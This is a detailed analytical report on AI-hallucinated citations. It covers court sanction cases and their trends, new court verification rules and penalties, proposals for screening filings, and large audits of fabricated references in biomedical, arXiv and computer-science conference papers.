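| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| 101–1,000 lawyers | 5 | 4% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 2% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

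Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the incidents even if all lawyers cited fabricated cases equally often. These shares therefore do not show that a lawyer in a small practice is more likely to do so. Comparing the risk would require the number of briefs each type of firm files. Large firms may also catch more errors internally, or correct them before a judge writes about them.

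The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and probate, which do not divide neatly into two sides. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days.

Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT, but others involved specialized legal products, including Westlaw's tools in six cases and LexisNexis's in three. Using a legal research product therefore does not remove the need to check citations. In *Withers*, a later example, both drafters used products made for legal work.

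### Whether the number of cases is falling

In April 2026 Charlotin said the rate was still increasing. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quotes him describing ten cases from ten courts in a single day. By November the *ABA Journal* was reporting a decline during 2026. Robert gives these figures for the year.

| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| January–March | 462 |
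| April–June | 435 |
| July–September | 376 |
| October to late November | 117 |

These add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 for all earlier years. Even if all 944 dated from 2025, the total for 2026 would already be 47% higher. The yearly total has therefore risen sharply, although the quarterly numbers have fallen since the start of the year.

Part of the quarterly decline comes from delays in finding cases. The database held about 2,184 cases in October, but by late November it held 2,217 from before October, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 of those later. An earlier count suggests a longer delay. Elite Content Marketer's *AI Hallucination Statistics* reports that the database had 2,041 cases on September 14. If the third quarter's rulings were spread evenly, about 110 from before that date were still missing from the database.

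The first and third quarters differ by only 86 cases, so a similar backlog in late November could account for much of the difference. The fourth quarter is even less comparable, because it was little more than half over and its latest rulings were the least likely to be in the database. The 6% fall from the first quarter to the second is more reliable, since Charlotin had almost five months after the end of June to find missing cases.

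The database's growth also points to a modest slowdown. It had 1,455 cases on May 17 and grew by about five a day until mid-September, then by about four a day until Robert's article on November 23. That rate also depends on how much searching Charlotin does and how many cases people send him. The rapid growth appears to have stopped and a small decline has probably begun, but the steep drop in the latest figures is not yet reliable.

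A ruling also comes well after the filing that caused it. The lawyers in *Withers* filed their briefs in November 2025, and the sanctions order followed seven months later. Rulings from autumn 2026 therefore partly reflect the tools people used in the spring or earlier.

Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, which is plausible because the strongest models now invent few authorities in some tests. More of the errors may also be escaping notice. If filers now cite real cases with false quotations, as Elrod observed, courts need longer to find the problem, and the number of rulings could fall faster than the number of faulty filings.

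### How the cases compare with all court filings

The documented cases are a tiny share of litigation. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 American cases with roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. Those lawsuits contain some 200 million filings, roughly 209,000 for every documented case. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

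Clio acknowledges that its figure covers only errors somebody caught. The comparison has another weakness, because many lawsuits end without anyone filing a brief that cites court decisions. The most useful figure would be the share of such briefs that contain a fabricated authority. To find it, researchers would have to check a random sample of briefs, including those nobody has questioned.

Self-represented litigants account for most of the documented cases of fabricated citations, and their numbers are growing. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented litigant rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* puts the number of such cases that year at 41,490, nearly double the average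 before generative AI.

Shah and Levy link the rise in self-represented cases to AI, partly because it is concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that they cannot prove this. It argues that they overlooked other causes, such as the economy, and relied on AI-detection software, which it considers suspect. The evidence for the rise does not depend on that software, but the link to AI partly does.

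Stanford researchers tested the reliability of AI-detection software on court documents. Stanford HAI reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County as AI-written, depending on its settings. (A complaint is the document that starts a lawsuit.) Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which gives a detector less evidence. Commercial detectors may also have been trained on little legal text.

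To calibrate the detectors, the researchers needed filings they could confidently attribute to AI. They took these from Charlotin's database and combined them with comparison documents to make a test called PhantomDocket. A method called ScoreMix then estimates how many filings resemble those containing hallucinations more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. The results suggest that the share of Santa Clara complaints drafted with AI assistance rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third of those examined in 2026.

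This is better evidence than an uncalibrated detector score, but it depends on the assumption that AI wrote the filings in the database. AI probably wrote most of them, although Charlotin includes some where no court confirmed AI use. People who file fabricated cases may also edit AI text less than careful users do, in which case the method would miss some well-edited filings.

Even a perfect estimate of AI use would not show how many authorities are fabricated. A complaint mainly sets out the facts and claims, while most citations to court decisions appear in later briefs. A complaint drafted with AI can also be accurate. When a lawyer does cite a fake case, it may be impossible to establish where it came from.

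## Courts: verification rules, penalties and screening at filing

Courts try to prevent fabricated citations by making filers vouch for the ones they submit and by punishing those who vouch for false ones. Some lawyers and researchers want courts to check citations at filing, before a judge or an opponent has spent time on the document.

### The duty that already existed

In federal trial courts, the duty to check citations comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates chatbots by decades. The rule binds anyone who signs or files a paper, including people without lawyers. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) points out that it applies to a fake citation whether a person or a program did the research.

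A judge who suspects a breach can order the filer to explain. Any penalty must be limited to what is needed to deter a repetition. An opponent can also ask for a penalty, but has to send the request to the filer first and wait 21 days. If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot take the request to the judge. The waiting period gets errors corrected quickly, but a careless filer may escape a penalty unless the judge acts without a request.

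Rule 11 does not govern appeals courts, but they can discipline the lawyers who appear before them under their own rules and their inherent power. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used both to sanction lawyers for fake citations in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026). Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* notes that the court presumably did not know whether the lawyers had used AI, because they never seriously answered its questions. A court can therefore punish fake citations without a special rule on AI.

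### What the new rules require

Courts have written new rules anyway. On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit, which hears appeals from six western and central states, became the first federal appeals court to adopt one. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, explained the reason in September, saying that lawyers already had to check their filings but the court kept receiving AI-assisted ones that nobody had checked properly.

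From January 1, 2027, lawyers and self-represented litigants in the 10th Circuit must certify that a human has verified all the authorities and quotations in an AI-assisted filing, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, adds that filers must also confirm that the decisions support their arguments, so checking that a decision exists is not enough.

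If a filer breaks the rule, the Tenth Circuit can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose a fine, make the filer pay the opponent's costs and start disciplinary proceedings, which may end a lawyer's right to appear there. The court can penalize the lawyer, the client or both.

The Fifth Circuit had proposed a similar rule. Its draft, reprinted in Reason's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*, would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that they had reviewed everything it produced. The court dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit received only a few comments on its own draft.

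Anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court must now represent that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" (Ambrogi, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule*). The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI. Florida's Supreme Court issued it on May 28, 2026, put it into force on June 15 and invited comments until August. After giving the signer a chance to respond, a judge can reprimand them, hold them in contempt, strike the document, dismiss the case or order payment of costs and legal fees.

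Under Florida's wording, a judge does not have to establish where a false citation came from, which may be impossible if the lawyer denies using AI. The wording is less clear about a real case cited for a point it does not support, because a judge could read "accurately cited" as covering only the name, volume and page. This ambiguity matters more if AI errors are now often false quotations from real cases, as Chief Judge Elrod observed in *Fletcher*.

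Other states have settled on different wording:

- **New York.** A statewide rule took effect on June 1, 2026. LexBlog reprints its model text, under which anyone who used AI certifies, by signing, that they have carefully reviewed the paper and that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. They do not have to disclose that they used AI.
- **Connecticut.** Lawyers and self-represented litigants must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that a breach can end the case.
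- **Oklahoma.** In the state's highest criminal court, a person responsible for the document must verify any part that AI wrote or modified. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026) allows the court to strike the document, find the filer in contempt or treat the affected issue as waived.

The last of those Oklahoma penalties is troubling in a criminal appeal, because a defendant could lose a good argument through the lawyer's carelessness. In *United States v. Farris* in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit penalized the lawyer instead. It removed a court-appointed lawyer who had admitted drafting a defendant's appeal briefs with AI and refused to pay him for the work, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

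Pennsylvania has not decided whether to adopt an AI verification rule for lawyers and other filers. Couloumbis (2026), in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*, reported in November that a committee advising the state's Supreme Court was considering one. Some counties have already acted. Butler County adopted a procedure for sworn statements about AI use in 2024, and Westmoreland County posted a similar order in March 2026. Evans Legal, in *Westmoreland Co. Order for Generative AI*, doubts that the Westmoreland order is in force, because there is no record that the county published it in the state's official bulletin.

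Courts also differ on who may do the checking. Oklahoma accepts any person responsible for the document. A stricter ruling, covered in Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026), required a lawyer to do it.

#### England

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), England's High Court relied on existing professional duties to hold that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The court heard the case together with a claim against Qatar National Bank, in which 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist and the solicitor had relied on the client's own research. The penalties it listed range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also said that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must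 take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted in 2026 on whether court rules should go further. Its interim proposals did not require a declaration of AI use for legal arguments if a named lawyer took responsibility for them. They required declarations mainly for evidence, such as witness statements. This approach depends on professional discipline, so it has little effect on people who represent themselves.

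### Why certificates and disclosures do not find fakes

According to National Law Review, at least 300 American judges had adopted standing orders (general instructions for all of a judge's cases) or local rules on AI by the end of 2025. Many require filers to disclose AI use. In the Northern District of Texas, the disclosure must appear on the first page of a brief, and the judge can then ask which parts AI prepared (Yeary, 2026). One federal judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* in the District of Colorado requires a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft the filing.

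Ryan Walter argues in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) that such requirements add nothing practical to Rule 11. A court learns that a certificate is false only after somebody finds the false citation. Oklahoma's presiding criminal appeals judge similarly wrote of that court's own rule that a lawyer's signature already certifies every citation and quotation. The Illinois Supreme Court has advised judges not to require disclosure, but several Illinois judges still do.

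Walter is right that a certificate does not by itself show that the citations are real, since the person who signs it may have skipped the check. Requiring one can still warn people who do not know that AI invents cases, and it makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Disclosure of AI use could also help a court decide which filings to examine, but only if careless users are candid. The lawyer in *Fletcher* admitted using AI only when the court asked directly.

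Because local rules vary, a lawyer may not know whether AI is permitted until the court assigns a judge. Florida adopted its statewide rule mainly to replace local orders on disclosure and certification.

### The range of penalties

Some penalties are small. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit ordered Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer suing Frontier Airlines, to pay $1,000 for a brief that cited several non-existent cases, and sent its order to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Law360's *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief* reports that New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a defense lawyer $5,000 over errors in the appeal of a murder conviction.

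A modest fine can come with a more serious penalty. In June 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $1,500 and suspended him from practicing in that court for six months, according to Tort Talk's *Artificial Citations Lands Another Attorney in Trouble in Pennsylvania* (2026).

The largest sums are usually the opponent's legal fees. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes the following cases.

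| Case | Date | Money | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ByoPlanet v. Gilstrap*, Florida | 2025 | More than $85,000 in fees | Disciplinary referral |
| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, Illinois | December 2025 | $10,000 from a lawyer, $49,500 from the firm | |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit | Early 2026 | $15,000 from each lawyer, more than $30,000 in fees, double costs | Referral to the chief judge |
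| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | March 2026 | $15,500, plus more than $94,000 in fees | Claims dismissed for good |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, Alabama | March 2026 | More than $47,000 in fees | Three-month suspension, removal from the case, public reprimand, disciplinary referral |
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope*, Alabama | March 2026 | More than $55,000 in fees | Public notice of the ruling in the lawyer's other cases, disciplinary referral |

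The *Heimkes* court went as far as recommending that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice.

A fee award depends on how much work the opponent had to do, so similar errors can cost one lawyer $1,000 and another tens of thousands. Other misconduct also raises the total, as in *Couvrette*, where the plaintiffs' lawyers had given a false word count and broken several rules on evidence. The local lawyer in that case had to pay 15% of the fees for failing to take a meaningful part in it.

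Self-represented litigants can also lose their cases for misusing AI. The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Rashonna Moore's employment discrimination claims because of a missed deadline. In its *Order and Judgment*, the court added that it would otherwise have dismissed her appeal as a penalty for her misuse of AI.

### Whether penalties deter

Some judges think small penalties do not work. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct" (quoted in Liu et al.). Case counts appear to support this view. UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases involving AI errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, more than double the 2025 pace.

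However, a rising count does not prove that penalties have no effect, because more people were using AI to write filings and the number might have risen faster without the penalties. The later decline in Charlotin's worldwide figures does not prove that penalties work, either. Henderson reports that Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and greater awareness of hallucinations. News of large penalties probably contributed to that awareness, but the totals don't show how much.

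Individual cases offer a little more evidence on deterrence. Kathleen Wilson, one of the lawyers in *Withers*, filed more fabricated authorities elsewhere while the court was still deciding on her penalty, so the prospect of a penalty evidently did not deter her. In July 2025, a Colorado federal court sanctioned two lawyers for a brief with "nearly thirty defective citations", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Court Sanctions Attorneys for Submitting Brief with AI-Generated False Citations* (2025). UIC Law Library found errors by the same pair in three district courts, but these bear on deterrence only if some of the filings came after the sanction.

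A simple calculation shows why a small fine may fail. Let *c* be the cost of checking a brief, *p* the chance that an unchecked brief contains a fabricated authority, *q* the chance that someone catches it and *S* the penalty. Checking saves the lawyer money on average if:

*p* × *q* × *S* > *c*

Suppose checking a brief takes $900 worth of a lawyer's time, half of unchecked briefs contain a fabrication, and courts or opponents catch one in five of those. The penalty then has to exceed $9,000 for checking to save the lawyer money on average. If a better model cuts the share of unchecked briefs with a fabrication to one in eight, the penalty has to exceed $36,000. These figures are invented and leave out the damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may matter more than the fine, but they suggest that a fixed penalty gives lawyers less reason to check as models improve. Increasing the chance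 of detection works as well as increasing the penalty, and it does not require ruining the few people who get caught.

Penalties cannot deter people who do not know that a chatbot may invent cases. Liu and colleagues found that court guides for self-represented litigants, such as a New Jersey guide from December 2024, do not mention the problem. They recommend that courts explain the risk and the possible penalties, and give people an easy way to check their citations.

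The new rules allow a better test, in which researchers could check random samples of briefs filed in the Tenth Circuit before and after January 2027 for fabricated citations, and compare the change with that in appeals courts without such a rule. The result would not depend on how many fabrications opponents and judges notice, because researchers would check every sampled brief.

### Whether a lawyer must check the opponent's citations

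Courts generally make the person who files a document responsible for checking it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that summarizes court orders on AI, describes a ruling that neither the judge nor the other side's lawyer is responsible for checking a filing for errors. The judge struck one party's reply but allowed the party to file a corrected one. Future filings had to identify any AI tools used and the passages they had produced.

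Lawyers can hurt their own side by not checking an opponent's citations. In *Al-Hamim*, Colorado's Court of Appeals decided not to penalize a litigant who cited non-existent cases, partly because the other side's lawyer had neither reported them nor asked for sanctions. Spencer Fane's *Can't Say They Didn't Warn You* concludes that lawyers should always check an opponent's citations, including whether the cases support the argument. The California court in *Noland* likewise refused to compensate a lawyer who had not noticed the other side's false quotations.

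Opponents can prompt a court to act just by saying that they cannot find the cited cases. Frontier's lawyers mentioned in their response to Amarsingh's appeal that they had been "unable to locate several cases", and the Tenth Circuit then ordered her to explain (Colorado Politics, 2026).

### Checking citations at submission

#### Compulsory hyperlinks

*Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* proposes that every citation in an electronic filing should link to an official source or a reputable legal database. The link would have to work on the day of filing. A lawyer who cited an invented case would find nothing to link to, and a judge could open each real case with a click. A 2020 order in New York's Commercial Division set a partial precedent before chatbots were widely used, by allowing judges to require links to decisions and statutes.

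Contrary to the proposal, a hallucinated case can sometimes be hyperlinked. A link built from the volume and page given for "Petersen v. Iran Air", one of the fabricated cases in *Mata*, would have opened a real decision with a different name. Links to a subscription database are also useless to an opponent without a subscription.

The model rule exempts self-represented litigants unless a judge orders otherwise, so it would not cover the group responsible for most of the documented cases of fabricated citations. Extending it to them would be difficult, since many lack access to the databases. The rule would add little work for careful lawyers, because they would already have found the page to link to when they looked up the case.

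#### Attached copies

Walter proposes requiring lawyers to submit a copy of every case they cite. The court's electronic filing system would compare the brief's list of authorities with the attached copies and reject the filing if any were missing. Walter reasons that a fabricated case could never pass because it has no text.

*Mata* is a counterexample, because the lawyers there filed copies of the fabricated opinions, which ChatGPT had written. A system that only matched the names of the attached files against the citations would have accepted them. To catch them, it would have to compare each copy with an independent record of the decision, and a court with that record would hardly need the copy. Copies would be more useful for the support check, because an opponent or law clerk could check quotations against them without paying for a database.

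#### Automated screening

A court could also look up the citations itself. Liu and colleagues suggest a tool that flags possible problems at filing or just before it. They note that law clerks already screen some filings by self-represented litigants, and that Stanford and Los Angeles County have introduced AI tools to look for defects in default judgments, which courts give against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. These cases are a sensible place to start because no active opponent is there to notice an error.

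The Los Angeles court has also piloted Learned Hand, an AI program that helps judges and their staff work through filings. A program used in a judge's office can catch a fabricated case before it enters a ruling, but only after the opponent has had to answer the brief.

Screening at filing should warn people rather than reject their documents, because checkers raise many false alarms. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of real citations would flag about one in ten accurate briefs with ten citations. Rejecting those briefs could make innocent filers miss deadlines. A warning would let the filer correct a fabricated citation or explain where a real case can be found. It would also alert self-represented litigants who didn't know there was a problem.

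### Whether courts can afford it

Slomanson (2026), in *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget*, objects that California's emerging rules risk straining courts that already have limited resources. The same concern applies elsewhere. Hoffman (2026), in *Pa. Supreme Court Justices Talk AI, Looming Financial Troubles*, reports that legislators at a March 2026 budget hearing asked two Pennsylvania Supreme Court justices about rules for lawyers who use AI and whether the courts were heading for a "fiscal cliff". Federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025.

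The objection is strongest against making judges and clerks read every cited case. It is weaker against an automated check that the cited cases exist, since CourtListener already looks up hundreds of citations at a time for free. Most of the work would be examining the flagged citations, and a court could shift much of it to filers by asking them for a copy. Not screening also creates work for courts, as in *Whiting*, where the judges had to verify each citation individually once they had found that some were fake.

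### Who can read the law reports

The Tenth Circuit, Florida and Connecticut impose the same verification duty on self-represented litigants as on lawyers. However, many American opinions are available only on Westlaw or LexisNexis, and some are on neither. A person without a subscription can often confirm for free that a case exists, but may be unable to check a quotation or page number.

Requiring people to read every case they cite would be reasonable and would prevent most fabrications, but it would also leave people without money unable to use decisions that their opponents can cite. Liu and colleagues therefore want courts to provide free access to all law reports and to official versions of the opinions, with the original page numbers.

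CanLII, a free non-profit database, covers every Canadian jurisdiction and contains most court opinions, so Canadian judges can fairly expect a person without a lawyer to look up a case before citing it. But CanLII does not allow automated access, so open-source checkers cannot search it. In the United States, CourtListener allows automated lookups but lacks many decisions. A court that wanted both to hold self-represented litigants to a verification rule and to screen their filings automatically would need a database that is complete, free and open to software.

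## Journals and preprint servers: how many fabricated references get through

The court figures cover only the fabrications that somebody noticed. Scholarly papers are easier to survey because most of their reference lists are online, so a program can look up millions of references, including those in papers that nobody has questioned.

Two very large audits appeared in May 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated the total number of fabricated references from the rise in unmatched references since before chatbots. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University looked for individual references that it could show were fabricated. The two audits' rates for biomedical papers from the second half of 2025 differ by a factor of about 20.

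### Estimating the total from unmatched references

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, most of them released since January 2020. The papers came from arXiv, from bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), from SSRN (a repository of working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities) and from a 10% random sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for the title of each reference in four stages:

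1. They looked for the title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, picked out entries that were not academic references, and the team excluded them. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles more carefully and repeated the search, which left 1.54%, or about 1.7 million references.
4. They searched Google Scholar for those. A reference passed if Scholar had a clear record of the work, or if several papers cited the same title.

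The team did not try to establish which of the references that failed all four stages were fabricated. The unmatched rate had been fairly steady until late 2022, so they treated that level as ordinary error and subtracted it:

estimated fabrication rate = current unmatched rate − unmatched rate before chatbots

If 5 of every 1,000 references had no match in 2022 and 9 had none in 2025, the estimate is four fabrications per 1,000, although nobody can tell which four of the nine they are. The team used a regression, but the principle is the same.

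Text extraction was already garbling references before chatbots, so subtracting a baseline guards against the mistake behind the 17% figure that İlter withdrew. The subtraction works only if ordinary errors continue at the old rate. If authors now cite more works that the indexes cover poorly, such as very recent preprints, some of the rise comes from real sources. Zhao and colleagues varied their assumptions and got similar results. They also found higher fabrication rates in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a moderate correlation of 0.44.

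| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated fabrications that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they had to scale up from the 10% sample, so an error in the fabrication rate for that sample would affect the total most.

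The fabricated references were spread thinly across papers rather than concentrated in a few. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 1.4 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.02 points. SSRN had the largest increase in the latter group, at 2 points, but its share of papers in the former group rose by 7.4 points.

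### Confirming individual fabrications

Topaz and four colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million open-access papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 18, 2026, and published the results as a letter in *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* puts the number of references in those papers at 126 million. The team verified 97.1 million of them, leaving out those without a suitable identifier. Tay and Practical Neurology say this meant a PubMed identifier, while Badalova and Mayr write that a DOI also qualified.

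The program retrieved the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference. If they did not match, it searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A language model helped filter out harmless differences, such as shortened titles, and people checked a sample of the results.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

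The number of fabricated references grew somewhat faster than the number of affected papers. Tay reports that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The average affected paper therefore contained slightly more than one fabricated reference in 2023 and about 1.6 in early 2026. Overall, 91% of affected papers had only one or two. But in a 2025 surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

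Human reviewers checked 500 records. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91%. If that means the reviewers confirmed 91% of the flagged references as fabricated, around 360 of the 4,046 could be real works. The check did not measure how many fabrications the program missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter also lacks considerable detail about its methods.

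Both audits date the steepest rise to mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz attributes the gap to publishing delays, since a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. But those delays account for little more than half a year, and they cannot explain the same timing on arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants that supply citations automatically. This fits the dates better, although neither team tested its explanation.

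### Why the two rates are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of PubMed Central references were fabricated in August 2025. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They verified about 39 references per paper, so this is a rate of about 0.013%.

Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's team left out. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the team could count it only if its reference carried another work's identifier. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article argued that publishers or PubMed Central itself had added many of these mismatched identifiers, using software that attaches the closest match, because few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers.

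The omitted references made up about 23% of the total. If the two audits covered similar papers, about 1.1% of the omitted references would have to be fabricated for the 0.27% rate to be right. That rate is high but below the estimate for SSRN, so the omissions could explain almost the entire gap, though nobody has checked the omitted references.

Zhao and colleagues also used a looser standard of proof than Topaz's team. They counted the whole rise in unmatched references, which may include some real works, while Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated only after finding both a mismatched record and no trace of the title.

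Both methods search by title, so they miss chimeric references that keep a real title. There could be many of these. Denny and colleagues manually confirmed 30 fabricated references in computing education papers, of which 17 combined a real title with at least one false author and 13 were entirely invented.

The baseline method is better for showing how large the problem is and how fast it is growing, but its result cannot justify action against any particular paper. An editor could recheck one of the fabrications Topaz's team identified and then act on it, and the team's count is a reasonable minimum for open-access biomedical papers. Neither audit proves that a language model wrote a given reference. Topaz's team also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers that are often fabricated. In one journal, they found 15 fabricated references across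 11 papers from a single year. The papers covered unrelated subjects, but the same two author names kept recurring on them.

### What passes moderation and peer review

Moderators at arXiv, assisted by screening software, reject some submissions before they appear. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that the share of fabricated references in them had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to it still reached the site.

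Moderators do not systematically check references, so this does not measure how well they would spot a fabrication if they looked. The manuscripts they stopped probably had other faults.

To measure the effect of peer review, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' fabricated references. An author, reviewer or editor must have removed the rest, but the comparison does not show which.

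This result covers only papers that a journal accepted. If a preprint was rejected because of its fabricated references, none of them were counted, because there was no published version to trace. The 85.3% therefore measures how rarely journals remove fabricated references from the papers they publish, and the share of all submitted fabrications that reach print should be lower. The 85.3% also can't be multiplied by the arXiv figure, because the two percentages come from different servers.

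Some evidence suggests that journals stop many affected papers altogether. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), Joe Shockman, chief executive of the reference-checking company Grounded AI, says its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. He sees this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of them. But the comparison comes from pilot projects by a company that sells the software. Journals also reject weak papers for many reasons, so the difference does not show that anyone noticed the references.

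*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found a smaller difference in computational linguistics. The study's program flagged at least one reference in 24.3% of the public submissions from the May 2025 review round, which supplied papers to the EMNLP conference, and in 18.8% of the papers that EMNLP published. Fewer than one submission in five was public, and most flags in the published papers were false alarms, so the difference is only weak evidence that review filters out fabrications.

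### Counts at computer science conferences

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from six meetings of three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. They extracted 741,656 references and kept those that appeared to cite arXiv or the field's own online library. A program then flagged a reference if no title in the databases was at least 90% similar. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these by hand, moving on to the next paper as soon as they confirmed one fabrication.

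The study found fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP in November 2025. These figures are minimums because the initial selection left out most references to other publishers.

Papers with more flags were more likely to contain a fabricated reference. Fabrications appeared in 5% of papers with one flag, 61% of those with four, and all ten with nine or more. Extraction errors and missing records usually affect one or two references in a paper, so they are much less likely to explain a cluster of flags. But most papers with fabrications had only one or two flags. A conference that examined only papers with at least four flags would have found 59 of the 295 papers with fabrications.

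In January 2026, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, for the checking company GPTZero. Their report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, attributes the 100 confirmed fabrications to 51 papers in the text but 53 in a table heading. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyzes the same 100 fabrications and also gives 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. Three to five expert researchers had reviewed each paper.

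Some of these references contained placeholders. One paired a real article's title with the names "John Doe and Jane Smith", another had "Firstname Lastname" as its author, and several had arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX". Others were harder to spot, such as one with a real title and conference but several wrong authors. A single paper contained at least 13 of the 100.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimated in *Phantom References* that roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 contained at least two probably fabricated references. They found a similar rate at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. Their NeurIPS figure is nearly five times GPTZero's, even though they counted only papers with at least two such references.

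GPTZero's figure is probably too low. The company wrote that it had found hundreds of fabrications but listed a round 100, so the list seems to be a set of examples. Russinovich's team may have overcounted, because they used their own program, RefChecker, which flagged half of the real references in Badalova and Mayr's small test. For this audit they ignored minor errors, such as a wrong year or venue, and searched the web again for unresolved references, which should have removed many false alarms. The true share of affected papers probably lies between the two figures.

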